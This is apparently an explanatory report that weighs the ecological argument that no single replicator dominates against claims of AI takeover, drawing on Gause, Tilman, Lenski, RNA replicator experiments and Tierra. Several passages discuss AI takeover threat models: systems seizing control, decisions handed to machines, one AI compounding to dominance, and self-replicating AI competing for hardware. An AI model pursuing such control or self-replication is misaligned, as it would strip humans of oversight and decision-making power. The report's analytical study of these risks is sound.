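# Ecological limits on a single replicator's dominance and what they imply for arguments about AI takeover

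## The argument from ecology and the terms it uses

Natural selection on Earth has had about four billion years to produce an organism that consumes or displaces all the others. Such an organism would have left an enormous number of offspring, but none has appeared. Some people conclude that a single AI system is also unlikely to take over the planet, and that if AI goes badly, the more likely result is damage, perhaps severe, that leaves most of the world intact. This argument from ecology bears on the debate over AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems will take from humans the power to decide what happens in the world.

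The argument predates current worries about AI. An early target was "grey goo", hypothetical microscopic robots that copy themselves by consuming living matter. In the August 2006 thread *Grey Vs. Blue?*, members of the community weblog MetaFilter argued about Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, a study of how fast such robots could eat the biosphere. A commenter, delmoi, wrote, "If grey goo were possible, it would have evolved already." Another, freedryk, argued that cells are already self-copying machines on that scale, and that competition from other cells, shortage of energy and scarcity of trace minerals hold them back.

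A commenter called KirkJobSluder gave the fullest version of the argument in the thread. An organism that could eat anything would have a huge advantage and ought to dominate every ecosystem, so its absence suggests that generality is inefficient. KirkJobSluder's explanation is that food comes as thousands of different compounds, each with its own shape and weak points, and an enzyme that splits the sugar in milk is useless to an organism living on bark. Enzymes also work best within limited ranges of temperature, acidity and salinity. An organism equipped for every food in every climate would have to build and maintain all that machinery, most of it idle at any given time, while the specialists around it carried only what they used.

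Another participant, namespan, objected that evolution falls well short of searching every possibility. Delmoi agreed and added that human design is a different kind of search, which might find something new where evolution had settled on a design that no small change improves. Delmoi's examples were wheels, roads and spaceships. This concession matters more for AI than for grey goo, because humans design AI systems.

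People who reject the argument also cite humans, plague, and the microbes that filled the air with oxygen as historical counterexamples. Defenders reply that the oxygen was a by-product that poisoned other organisms without the microbes taking their place, that a pathogen needs living hosts, and that humans are intelligent, whereas the worry was about mindless goo. The reply about humans may be fair in a dispute about nanotechnology, but in a dispute about AI it concedes the point, because the new replicator is supposed to be intelligent.

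### Replicator, lineage and niche

A replicator is anything that copies itself or is copied, and whose features affect how often this happens. A bacterium in milk is a simple example. If it digests milk sugar well, it divides sooner, and more bacteria like it follow. An AI model can also fit the definition, although it does not divide. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats each running copy of an AI model as an individual in a model of natural selection. The copy brings in resources such as revenue and attention, which can fund further copies, so a model that earns more can multiply faster. A copy's "yield" is the number of new copies it funds in a normal cycle.

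A lineage is a replicator together with all its descendants, however different they have become. The lineage of the first flowering plant includes grasses, oaks and water lilies. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about AI in a note to any model that reads it, saying that after enough generations of selection, the model's descendants would no longer be that model.

A niche is the set of conditions and resources under which a population can sustain itself. The bacterium *Thermus aquaticus* thrives in hot springs at around 70 °C but cannot grow in a cold pond, so the pond is outside its niche.

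Whether anything has ever "filled every niche" depends on whether "anything" means a replicator or a lineage. All known cells descend from a common ancestor, so a single lineage occupies every niche in which cells live. If cells of unrelated origin once lived alongside it, they left no known descendants. Delmoi's own phrase for the living world, the "green goo" that already covers the planet, literally describes a complete takeover by one lineage. No replicator whose copies stayed alike has ever done the same. The argument from ecology depends on this narrower claim, and a believer in AI takeover can fairly ask why it is the relevant one.

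### Four meanings of dominance

"Dominance" is the most confusing of these terms because it can mean the greatest abundance, the widest range, the exclusion of all others, or control (the power to decide what happens to others, whether or not one replaces them). A population can have any one of these without the others.

Marine bacteria of the group SAR11 are among the most numerous organisms on Earth, but they do not have the widest range, since none of them grows on dry land. Grasses have a wide range, growing on every continent, including Antarctica, and they make up most of the plant cover of prairies and savannas. However, they exclude rather little, since many other plants grow among them. Wheat, also a grass, covers about two million square kilometres, but mainly because people sow it, and farmers work hard to keep other plants out of the fields.

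Humans are a tiny fraction of life by number and by weight, and bacteria still live in their intestines. But humans decide where wheat grows, which forests stand and how many cattle live. Humans have made cattle abundant by managing their breeding, but that abundance gives cattle no control over how they are managed. Measuring dominance by headcount or territory would miss this control, and could also miss humans coming under similar control.

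### Three outcomes

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth and existential risk, describes AI takeover as a takeover of "key decision making processes" and gives two reasons to expect it. The first is that humans make decisions orders of magnitude more slowly than machines, so keeping humans in the loop would hold back growth, which creates economic pressure to hand decisions over. The second is that transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy) may try to seize control because of how developers now build such systems. *The Economics of p(doom)* also predicts that power will concentrate. Small differences between rival systems would compound as the better ones gained computing hardware and improved themselves, until one might dominate the others. None of this requires AI systems to replace the organisms around them.

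Other takeover claims are far more sweeping. *But why would the AI kill us*, an online essay, tries to explain why an AI that was truly indifferent to humanity would destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth. This claim comes close to the ecologist's total sweep and is a natural target for the argument from ecology, although it does not strictly require the removal of microbes, which are not sentient.

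This report distinguishes three outcomes. In total dominance, one replicator or lineage fills every niche or removes all others. In control, it leaves others in existence but takes away their power to decide what happens to them. In partial disruption, it causes severe and perhaps lasting damage, but other populations persist outside its control. Control can be as bad for humans as total dominance, depending on what the controller does, and a world under control might still look ecologically diverse.

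### The four premises

The comments in the 2006 thread are brief and concern robots. What follows is a reconstruction of the argument, extended to AI and more explicit than anything its defenders wrote there:

1. No replicator has ever achieved total dominance.
2. The reasons for this are general, and not accidents of biology.
3. AI systems would face the same reasons.
4. A takeover requires total dominance.

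These premises imply that an AI takeover is unlikely. The usual conclusion also includes the claim that partial disruption is more likely, but this depends on an unstated assumption that a powerful AI system would do some serious damage. The premises alone are equally compatible with no damage at all.

A single clear case would refute the claim that no replicator has achieved total dominance. If a whole lineage counts as one replicator, the shared ancestry of all cells is such a case, so a defender of the claim has to require that the copies remain alike. Under that definition, the claim is very secure for the present, because living things plainly vary. It is less secure for the remote past, because one of the earliest replicators could have displaced all the others and left no trace except its descendants.

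The claim that the reasons are general would fail if the limits came from the particular materials or history of life. KirkJobSluder's example of enzymes shows how hard it is to tell general limits from particular ones. Any machine that is good at one task may be worse at others. Or this tradeoff may be specific to proteins, which organisms must build in advance and cannot swap at will, in which case a designed system could escape it. The fact that nothing has taken over fits both explanations. It also fits a third, that a superior generalist is physically possible but no series of small, individually useful mutations ever led to one. Anyone defending the claim therefore needs a theory of why coexistence happens, with assumptions that can be checked in new cases.

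Even if such a theory exists, AI systems would have to fall under it, and the evidence so far is mixed. *The Economics of p(doom)* stresses that code allows perfect and costless copying, so clones could run on all available hardware, which no organism can match. But at most, only copying the file is costless. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, every running copy occupies a fixed amount of computing power, which somebody or something has to pay for. The same work notes that sameness is also a weakness, because a whole lineage can be hit at once by a failure of shared weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's behaviour), a break in the supply of hardware or energy, or a coordinated shutdown. *Self-Replicating Language Models* suggests that competition with humans for chips and energy has arguably begun, but holds that no one can say whether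 evolving AI systems would share a niche with humans. Refuting the premise would require showing that AI systems escape the limits that matter, not merely that they differ from bacteria.

The premise that a takeover requires total dominance is the easiest to attack, because a single coherent description of a takeover without such dominance would refute it. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes one, in which decisions are handed over. Someone could accept everything ecologists say about competition and coexistence and still expect that handover, just as a full account of why grasses never displaced other plants would not have predicted agriculture. A defender can fall back on a weaker premise, that controlling everyone would run into the same kind of limits as replacing everyone. But that premise is about power and organisation, and a record of which species persisted is poor evidence for it.

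### What a record of failures can show

Two difficulties remain even if the defender describes the historical record correctly. The first is that an AI replicator would differ from the organisms in that record. A long run of failures is good evidence about the next attempt when the attempts are alike. Four billion years of organisms that arose by mutation and selection therefore justify confidence about the next such organism, but they are much weaker evidence about a replicator that engineers design, that people copy on purpose, and that may be able to redesign itself. Before humans appeared, the same reasoning would have supported the prediction that no species would ever live on every continent and travel to the Moon.

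The second difficulty is an observer selection effect. If one replicator had eliminated all others and its copies had stayed alike ever since, no people would exist to discuss it. Anyone who looks back will therefore find that no such sweep occurred, however probable it was.

People disagree about whether our own existence is evidence that a sweep by a single replicator is unlikely. Suppose we divide the history of life into 40 periods of 100 million years, and let *q* be the chance in each period of a sweep that permanently rules out observers. The chance of getting through all 40 is (1 − *q*)^40, which is about 67 per cent if *q* is 1 per cent and about 1.5 per cent if *q* is 10 per cent. People who count their own existence as evidence will therefore favour the lower figure by about 45 to 1. People who take their existence as given will say that they were bound to find a history without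 a sweep under either figure, so they have learned nothing about *q* from finding one.

The filter is much weaker for lesser disasters. *We live in the luckiest timeline*, an essay on survivorship bias in debates about existential risk, observes that nobody lives in the world that the Cold War destroyed. A commenter replied that an event that would at worst have killed a quarter of the world's population cannot support that kind of inference, especially if one draws no opposite inference from the world wars that did happen. The reply is sound, because three quarters of the possible observers would remain. But it creates a problem for the argument from ecology. Permanent total sweeps, unlike partial disruptions, leave no witnesses, so observers would find a record of many partial disruptions and no total sweeps even if total sweeps were fairly common across all the planets where life begins.

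Some evidence is unaffected by the filter. After an early enough sweep, the winner's descendants could have diversified again and eventually produced observers, who would see a tree of life whose branches all met at the date of the sweep. The actual branches go back much further. Bacteria and archaea, two great groups of single-celled organisms, separated more than three billion years ago, and both are still abundant. No member of either group has eliminated the other group since, even during the long period when a sweep would have left enough time for observers to evolve afterwards.

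## When one competitor excludes the others

A theory of why no replicator has achieved total dominance must also explain why one competitor sometimes eliminates another. Biologists have produced such eliminations in the laboratory since the 1930s, but only by setting up very particular conditions. Those conditions show what usually prevents elimination.

### Gause's experiments

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Russian biologist Georgy Gause described growing two species of *Paramecium*, single-celled pond organisms that eat bacteria, first separately and then together. He kept them in small tubes of salt water with a measured dose of one species of bacterium, which could not multiply there. Every day he spun the tubes in a centrifuge and replaced the old liquid with fresh liquid containing the same dose of bacteria, so food arrived at a constant rate and waste did not build up.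 He also removed, counted and destroyed a tenth of the population each day.

Grown separately, both species multiplied and then levelled off. On the smaller of two food doses, *P. aurelia* reached a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* reached 64. Grown together, they increased for about five days, to roughly 65 and 25 units respectively. Gause calculated that *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as the same volume of *P. aurelia*, so the mixture was eating as much as 106 units of *P. aurelia* would, which left no spare food. From then on, each species could grow only at the other's expense. Gause removed a tenth of each population every day to count it, and *P. aurelia* replaced its losses faster, so its share rose until *P. caudatum* was gone.

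*P. aurelia*'s advantage depended on the conditions. It apparently won because it tolerated the waste products of the bacterium Gause had chosen as food. In later work without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, and Gause concluded that either species could win, depending on whether fast feeding or resistance to waste mattered more. Flores, in *An axiomatic theory for interaction between species in ecology*, describes a similar result in flour beetles. One of the two species always disappeared. Temperature and humidity usually determined which one, but at intermediate values chance did.

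Textbooks often present these experiments alongside a coexisting pair that is not in Gause's 1934 list of pairings. *The Principles of Biocoenology*, Gause's 1936 review, dates that pairing to work published in 1935. *P. aurelia* lived with a third species, *P. bursaria*, in tubes that contained both bacteria and yeast. *P. aurelia* fed mainly on bacteria floating in the upper liquid, while *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast that settled at the bottom. Within limits, the two populations returned to the same balance after a disturbance left too many of one species. Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* instead pairs *P. bursaria* with *P. caudatum*, and gives the same explanation for their coexistence.

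The division of food may not be the whole explanation. Pritchard, Porter and Montagnes (2016), in *Did Gause Have a Yeast Infection?*, found that *P. aurelia* could not grow on yeast, and concluded that bacteria had contaminated Gause's yeast cultures. *P. bursaria* also carries green algae inside its cell, which make sugars from light. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* reports an experiment in which *P. bursaria* with its algae coexisted with a competitor that ate the same bacteria, but one species excluded the other when the algae were absent. Whichever food source mattered most in Gause's tubes, *P. bursaria* persisted because it had one that its competitor could not use as well.

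Under the principle of competitive exclusion, when two populations depend on the same limiting resource in the same way under steady conditions, one eventually disappears. For this to happen, according to Flores, the resource must not vary in time or space, no migrants may arrive, neither species may evolve, and the two must not divide the resource. Gause deliberately met these conditions, and wrote that the tubes contained "but a single niche". In nature, he expected a species to win in one niche and lose in another, and cited closely related terns that live side by side in slightly different niches. Exclusion is therefore a real form of takeover, but it is limited to one niche.

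### The lowest resource level wins

The American ecologist David Tilman developed a way to predict the winner from each species' behaviour when it grows alone. Suppose that the algae in a lake all need one nutrient, such as phosphate. Let *N* be the number of algae of one type, *R* the concentration of the nutrient in the water, *a* the rate at which each alga reproduces per unit of nutrient, and *d* its death rate, including losses to grazers. Then

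dN/dt = N(aR − d)

Births match deaths when *aR* = *d*, so the population holds steady at a nutrient level of

R* = d/a

When the nutrient level *R* is above R\*, the algae multiply and take up more nutrient, which lowers *R*. When it is below R\*, they die faster than they reproduce, and *R* recovers. If the nutrient supply is steady and large enough to support the algae, they bring *R* to R\* and hold it there. A competitor that needs a higher level cannot replace its losses.

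Suppose a resident alga has *a* = 1.0 and *d* = 0.5. Its R* is 0.5, so the water contains 0.5 units of nutrient when a newcomer arrives. The newcomer has *a* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.5, so it needs 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 units to sustain itself. At 0.5 units, its growth rate is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.1, and it dies out.

Now suppose that grazers spare the newcomer, and its death rate falls to 0.3. It needs only 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 units of nutrient, and at 0.5 units its growth rate is +0.1. As it multiplies, it lowers the nutrient level towards 0.375, where the resident's growth rate is 0.375 − 0.5 = −0.125. The resident disappears, although it is still better at turning nutrient into offspring. Ecologists call this kind of advantage enemy release when a species gains it by leaving its enemies behind.

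The figures −0.1 and +0.1 are the newcomer's invasion fitness, its growth rate while it is rare among established residents. Invasion fitness depends on the setting as well as the newcomer, because the residents determine how much of the resource is left and the surroundings affect the death rate. It also provides a test for coexistence. Badwey (2026) explains in *Comparing Methods of Quantifying Coexistence Using Protist Microcosms* that species can coexist only if each can increase from rarity, although estimates of this ability can depend on the mathematical model the researcher fits. Two algae that share a single nutrient under steady conditions always fail this test, because each would need a lower R* than the other.

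This reasoning applies to anything that needs a shared resource to multiply and suffers losses at a steady rate, whether or not it is alive. This gives some support to the premise that the limits on dominance are general and not accidents of biology. But the same equations allow a newcomer to displace the residents whenever it can live on less of the resource than they can, so the argument from ecology depends on whatever prevents that from happening everywhere.

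### What prevents exclusion

Several competitors can coexist when several resources are limiting. If one alga has the lower R* for phosphate and another has the lower R* for silicate, each can persist where the other nutrient is not scarce enough to exclude it. Tilman tested this in 1977 with two diatoms, algae that build shells of silica. Both survived at some ratios of silicate to phosphate, but one was lost at others. At a steady state, such differences can support no more competitors than there are limiting resources. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* applies this limit to the earliest replicating molecules. Four kinds of chemical building block can sustain at most four kinds of paired strand, unless something else regulates the strands' numbers.

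That ceiling makes it puzzling that a lake or a patch of ocean may contain dozens of species of phytoplankton, drifting microbes that live on light and compete in well-stirred water for a handful of nutrients. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson called this the paradox of the plankton in 1961. His explanation, which *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (Stevenson, 2022) quotes, was "a permanent failure to achieve equilibrium". If the seasons change about as fast as one species can eliminate another, the advantage may pass to a different species before the elimination is complete. Much slower change would leave time for the elimination, and much faster change would average out, so the species would in effect face steady conditions.

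Stevenson tested the idea in a computer simulation in which two species gathered the same food and differed only in how readily they bred. In constant conditions, ten fast breeders introduced among 100 slow breeders eliminated them every time, after an average of 654 generations. When the newcomers bred somewhat less readily, this took 1,223 generations. When Stevenson alternated summers and winters, both species could sometimes persist, because the slow breeders entered the winter with more stored food and the fast breeders recovered quickly from very low numbers in spring. Changing conditions help only when competitors respond to them differently, and in this simulation both species persisted only within a narrow range of season lengths and breeding rates.

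Space can protect a weaker competitor if the stronger one spreads slowly. On a shore with many rock pools, for example, storms might empty a tenth of the occupied pools each year. A strong competitor that colonises at a rate of 0.2 a year will end up in half the pools, where its gains (0.2 × 0.5) equal its losses (0.1). A weak competitor can live only in the other half, and each year it loses a tenth of its pools to storms and another tenth to the strong competitor. To persist, it must colonise at a rate above 0.4 (0.2 ÷ 0.5), twice the strong competitor's rate. The weak competitor's survival therefore depends on a trade-off between competitive strength and speed of spread, and it would disappear if the strong competitor also spread fastest.

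Space also matters when one organism eats another. Gause put *Paramecium* in tubes of clear liquid with *Didinium*, a microbe that hunts it. The hunters ate every *Paramecium* and then starved. In other tubes Gause left a layer of oatmeal sediment, which *Paramecium* entered and *Didinium* did not. In some of these tubes the hunters still ate every *Paramecium*, but in others they starved first and the surviving *Paramecium* repopulated the tube.

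Enemies can also prevent exclusion, if they do the most damage to whichever type is commonest. The Norwegian microbiologist T. Frede Thingstad described how viruses could do this among marine bacteria in a model called "kill the winner". Each type of bacterium in the model has its own virus. Let *B* be the number of bacteria of one type, *V* the number of its viruses, *β* the rate at which viruses infect bacteria, *m* the number of new viruses that each infection releases, and *δ* the rate at which viruses decay. Then

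dV/dt = V(mβB − δ)

The viruses hold steady when *B* = *δ*/(*mβ*), which does not depend on the bacterium's growth rate. If the bacteria exceed this number, the viruses multiply and bring them down again. Doubling the bacterium's growth rate therefore raises the number of viruses but not the number of bacteria. A bacterium can still be very common if viruses rarely infect it, but not simply by growing fast.

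The nutrients that the winner leaves unused can support others. In the example of the two algae, with *d* at 0.5 for both, a virus that attacks only the resident could keep it too scarce to draw the nutrient down to 0.5. If the level stays above 0.625, the newcomer that failed before can now grow, and it multiplies until the nutrient falls to 0.625. At that level, the resident's reproduction rate of 0.625 equals its losses of 0.5 to ordinary deaths and 0.125 to the virus, so both types persist on one nutrient.

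This protection works only if the enemies target specific types and can attack the winner. Grazers that eat everything at the same rate give rare types no advantage, and viruses can't limit the numbers of a type they can't infect. Resistance to viruses is one reason for concern about mirror bacteria, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the usual molecules of life.

### Three growth laws

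The R* model assumes that individuals reproduce independently, so that at a given level of nutrient, twice as many algae produce twice as many offspring. Some replicators hinder their own copying as they become common, and others help it. A simple equation covers all three cases:

dx/dt = kx^p

Here *x* is the amount of a replicator, *k* is its efficiency, and the exponent *p* determines how growth depends on the amount already present. *The monetary growth order* (von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry, 2012) traces the analysis to the chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster, who studied how the first genetic molecules might have competed. According to *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, Eörs Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith used the equation to model evolution before life.

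Suppose two types compete, one with *k* = 2 and the other with *k* = 1, while a steady outflow removes the same fraction of each and keeps their total at 1. The type with the higher growth per unit, *kx*^(*p* − 1), gains share.

When *p* = 1/2, growth per unit is *k*/√*x*, which falls as a type becomes common. The two types balance when 2/√*x*₁ = 1/√*x*₂, which means the faster type is four times as abundant and neither disappears. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry cite a real example from 1986, a piece of DNA six units long that formed from two pieces of three units each. Finished copies stuck together in pairs, and a paired copy could not serve as a template for another.

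When *p* = 1, growth per unit is *k*. The faster-growing type gains share at every moment, whatever its current share, and eventually makes up the whole population. This law applies to Gause's paramecia and the algae once the food level is fixed.

When *p* = 2, growth per unit is *kx*, so being common is an advantage. The faster type gains only if 2*x*₁ is greater than *x*₂, so it must start with more than a third of the total. Otherwise the slower type eliminates it. This law applies when two copies must meet to make a third, or when replicators speed up one another's copying.

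| Starting share of the faster type | Final share, p = 1/2 | Final share, p = 1 | Final share, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

In *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, Kamimura and Kaneko (2017) call these outcomes survival of everyone, survival of the fittest and survival of the first.

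"Survival of everyone" overstates how many types can coexist. When *p* is below 1, the equation makes a type's growth rate rise without limit as the type becomes rarer, so nothing can die out. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, replaced the equation with a model of the pairing itself. A rare strand seldom meets another of its own kind, so pairing hardly slows it, but its growth rate still has a maximum. If the community as a whole grows faster than that, the strand disappears. In an example with ten types, Kovács and colleagues removed one type's tendency to pair, which let it grow exponentially. It excluded four of the other nine, whose maximum growth rates were lower than its own.

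*On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts* (2023) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that self-hindering types can exclude exponential ones but are never excluded by them. The disagreement seems to come from different assumptions about how a type behaves when it is rare, and the model of Kovács and colleagues is more realistic on this point because no molecule copies itself infinitely fast. Self-hindrance still preserves much variety. *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold* simulated finite populations and found that the vast majority of types persisted when populations were large and differences in copying rate were small.

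### A newcomer whose growth speeds up

The case of *p* = 2 matters most for arguments about AI takeover because many of them involve a system that grows faster as it grows larger. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry point to a similar pattern in business, the increasing returns that the economist Brian Arthur attributed to knowledge-based firms.

Accelerating growth is a handicap for a newcomer that starts small. If the residents grow the same way, a newcomer that is *r* times as efficient needs a starting share of more than 1/(1 + *r*) to gain on them. With a hundredfold advantage, it needs about 1 per cent. If it starts as one part in a million, it must be about a million times as efficient. Residents that grow exponentially are also an obstacle. If their growth per unit is 1 and the newcomer's is 4*x*, where *x* is its share of the total, the newcomer loses ground whenever it holds less than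 a quarter.

A newcomer could get past the threshold in several ways. It could grow exponentially at first and begin to grow faster than exponentially only once it was common. It could become common in a small, isolated place and spread from there, or enter a place with no residents. Something else could make the early copies, as people do when they install software on millions of machines. In that case, the newcomer's own growth rate while rare would hardly matter, and a calculation of invasion fitness that left out the people would be badly wrong.

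Once an accelerating type is established, it is very hard to displace. *Hypercycle*, an account of Eigen and Schuster's theory of molecules that help to copy one another, describes a "once-for-ever" selection in which even a more efficient latecomer is unlikely to replace the winner. Eigen and Schuster thought that this was how the genetic code, the nearly universal set of rules by which cells translate genes into proteins, became fixed. If they were right, one set of rules took over almost completely early in the history of life, but the organisms that use those rules now differ enormously.

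*The Economics of p(doom)* predicts that small differences between rival AI systems will compound until one dominates. By the same mathematics, which system wins depends on how they grow. The better system wins under exponential growth even if it starts late, but an early lead can defeat it under accelerating growth. Both results apply only to systems competing for the same pool of resources, so a system with a different source of income or hardware could survive.

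Acceleration can also end before the winner has excluded its competitors. Kamimura and Kaneko simulated two kinds of molecule that copied each other on a grid. Their growth accelerated when copying was slow enough for the molecules to spread out and mix. When copying was fast, the molecules formed a crowded cluster, and only those at the edge had room for new copies. The number of molecules then grew roughly as the square of time, which is slower than exponential growth and corresponds to *p* = 1/2.

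## Why the descendants of one replicator do not stay alike

A replicator that eliminated every competitor would still have to compete with its own descendants, because copying errors make some of them differ. If one variant does better in all conditions, it replaces the others and the population becomes uniform again. If each variant does better in some conditions, or does better while it is rare, several persist and the lineage splits. A single type of replicator can therefore remain totally dominant only if the population keeps returning to uniformity.

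### The Darwinian demon

In 1979 the biologist Richard Law imagined an organism, now called a Darwinian demon, that reproduces as soon as it is born, has infinitely many offspring and never dies. *The role of telomeres in the mechanisms and evolution of life-history trade-offs* uses the idea to introduce the problem of what prevents evolution from maximising both lifespan and number of offspring, since selection favours both.

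*Detecting context dependence in the expression of life history trade-offs* sets out the usual explanation, which is that an organism takes in a limited amount of energy. Energy that goes into eggs cannot also go into repairing the body, so there is a trade-off, in which a gain in one ability reduces performance in another. If trade-offs affected every ability that mattered, no organism could be the best competitor everywhere.

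This explanation assumes that an organism has a fixed amount of energy, but one that takes in more can spend more on everything. Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong compared this to household budgets in 1986. People with expensive houses often have expensive cars too, because they have more money to spend, even though money spent on a house can't also be spent on a car. A black garden ant queen lays nearly all her colony's eggs and can live for more than 20 years, while her workers live for a year or two. She can have both a long life and many offspring because the workers feed and protect her.

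Experiments also give mixed results. Albert Bennett and Richard Lenski kept 24 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* at 20 °C for 2,000 generations. Most, but not all, became worse at growing at 40 °C. Lenski had earlier found that bacteria that evolved resistance to a virus grew more slowly, but that later mutations reversed much of this slowdown. Some trade-offs therefore reflect whichever mutations happened to come first. The argument from ecology depends on trade-offs that further evolution cannot remove, and biologists have to establish those case by case.

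### Bacteria that began as one type

A single cell's descendants can diversify within days if conditions vary within their environment. Rainey and Travisano (1998), in *Adaptive radiation in a heterogeneous environment*, grew populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* from single cells in small containers of broth. After seven days in unshaken containers, most of the variants belonged to one of three main types. The original smooth type lived in the liquid, a "wrinkly spreader" formed a mat at the surface, where oxygen is plentiful, and a "fuzzy spreader" lived at the bottom. Competition between these specialists maintained the variety. In shaken containers, where conditions were the same throughout, the bacteria did not diversify.

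The shaken containers suggest that one type can remain the only one in a uniform environment for at least a week, but a much longer experiment suggests that it cannot do so indefinitely. In 1988 Lenski set up twelve populations of *E. coli* in flasks with glucose as the limiting food. According to Lenski's own account, *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, researchers move 1 per cent of each population to fresh medium every day, and the cells multiply for about 6.7 generations until the glucose runs out. The bacteria cannot exchange genes and the flasks contain no working viruses, so all the variety comes from mutation.

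After about 6,500 generations, one population split into two types, which researchers named L and S because they form large and small colonies on a plate. Benjamin Good and colleagues later sequenced frozen samples from the whole experiment. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* reports their finding that in nine of the twelve populations, two lineages evolved and coexisted for tens of thousands of generations (at 6.7 generations a day, 30,000 generations take about 12 years).

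Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023), in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, explained the coexistence of L and S with two trade-offs that researchers had already measured in another strain of *E. coli*. Very fast growth requires fermentation, which releases acetate, a substance that the bacteria can eat once the glucose is gone. If *λ* is a strain's growth rate on glucose and *λ*₀ is the rate above which it ferments, the rate *j* at which it releases acetate satisfies

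j ≥ α(λ − λ₀)

Fast growth also makes it harder to switch from glucose to acetate, because the cell has to run part of its chemistry in reverse. The delay before a strain can grow on acetate satisfies

T ≥ β/(λ_C − λ)

Here *α* and *β* are constants, and *λ*_C is the growth rate at which switching becomes impossible. Halving the gap between a strain's growth rate and *λ*_C doubles its shortest possible delay.

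L grows about 20 per cent faster than S on glucose, but it releases more acetate and takes longer to start eating it. S therefore does well when L is common, because there is plenty of acetate. When S is common, acetate is scarce and L gains from its faster growth on glucose. Each type can increase when rare, so neither eliminates the other.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this account by changing the food. When they added a large dose of acetate every day, S no longer depended on L to produce it, and L disappeared. L also disappeared when they replaced glucose with glycerol, because the bacteria release no acetate on glycerol and L grew more slowly on it. In their simulations, adding a distinct third strain always eliminated one of the three. This fits the limit of one competitor per limiting resource. But when the two strains coexisted, the experimenters were supplying only glucose, and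 the bacteria produced the acetate themselves.

Le Gac, Plucain and colleagues (2012), in *Ecological and evolutionary dynamics of coexisting lineages during a long-term experiment*, found that L gradually encroached on the niche of S over more than 30,000 generations. In bacteria from generation 40,000, L both grew faster on glucose and generally did better after the glucose had run out, which the original trade-off would not predict. S survived because it grew much better during the short period when glucose was running out.

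Those measurements come from Ascensao, Denk and colleagues (2023). *Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential* also tested what happens when one of the two types is missing. When S grew alone in twelve cultures, a new type appeared in two of them within about 60 generations. The new type did not appear in any of 48 cultures started from later generations of S in the usual medium, but in a richer broth it appeared in nearly all cultures within three days. Many of the new bacteria could increase when rare against S alone, but not when L and S were both present in their usual proportions. Diversification therefore slows or stops once the available niches are full, and an established pair of types can exclude a third as effectively as a single type excludes a second.

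### One molecule becomes five kinds

Bacteria have thousands of genes, and their tendency to diversify might depend on that complexity. In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) started with a far simpler replicator, a single type of RNA molecule carrying the instructions for an RNA-copying enzyme. They placed it in tiny water droplets in oil, with the cell parts needed to make proteins. In each round, they kept the droplets warm for five hours, diluted them fivefold with fresh droplets and stirred them to mix their contents. The experiment ran for 240 rounds, or 1,200 hours of copying.

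Some of the RNA molecules lost most of the instructions for the enzyme. These shorter molecules were parasites, since they could multiply only where complete "host" molecules supplied the enzyme. By the end there were three host lineages and two parasite lineages. Until round 190, each new host lineage's share of the hosts swung between undetectable and almost 100 per cent, so a measurement taken at a peak would have suggested that one lineage had taken over. After that, all three host lineages stayed above 3 per cent.

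The lineages came to depend on one another. One host's enzyme copied all five types, and one of the parasites could use only that enzyme. In a simulation based on the measured copying rates, removing this specialised parasite allowed its host to exclude another host. The parasite had held back the stronger competitor, as viruses do in the "kill the winner" model. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity*, a follow-up, reports a similar result: two hosts and a parasite could persist together over a wider range of copying rates than three hosts could.

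There are two reasons for caution. When Mizuuchi and colleagues isolated one molecule from each of the five lineages and mixed them, only four persisted. They suspect the fifth had relied on another type of RNA that they had not isolated. They also ran the experiment twice more, and several lineages again coexisted, but both runs branched off from the main one at about round 75. These runs therefore don't show how often an experiment started from scratch would end the same way.

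### Why replicators acquire parasites

Computer programs can acquire parasites too. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Ray wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. Its copies soon filled the memory, and from then on the system deleted programs to make room, starting with old ones and those that made many errors.

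Ray also made the copying unreliable. One bit changed for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so one in every 12 to 31 offspring contained an error. One error altered the marker at the start of the copying routine, which made the program measure its own length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lacked the routine. These short programs were faster to copy, and they could still multiply wherever a complete program was nearby, because programs in Tierra could run one another's code.

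Programs of 79 instructions then evolved that resisted the parasites, followed by a parasite of 51 instructions that got past the resistance. "Hyper-parasites" evolved next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine redirected the parasite's processor to making more hyper-parasites. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and completely dominated the memory, so something close to total dominance did occur in this small world for a time. The dominant programs were so similar to one another that some of their descendants came to rely on neighbours for part of the copying process, and cheats then invaded these groups. Within the first 100 million instructions, about a dozen sizes of program coexisted.

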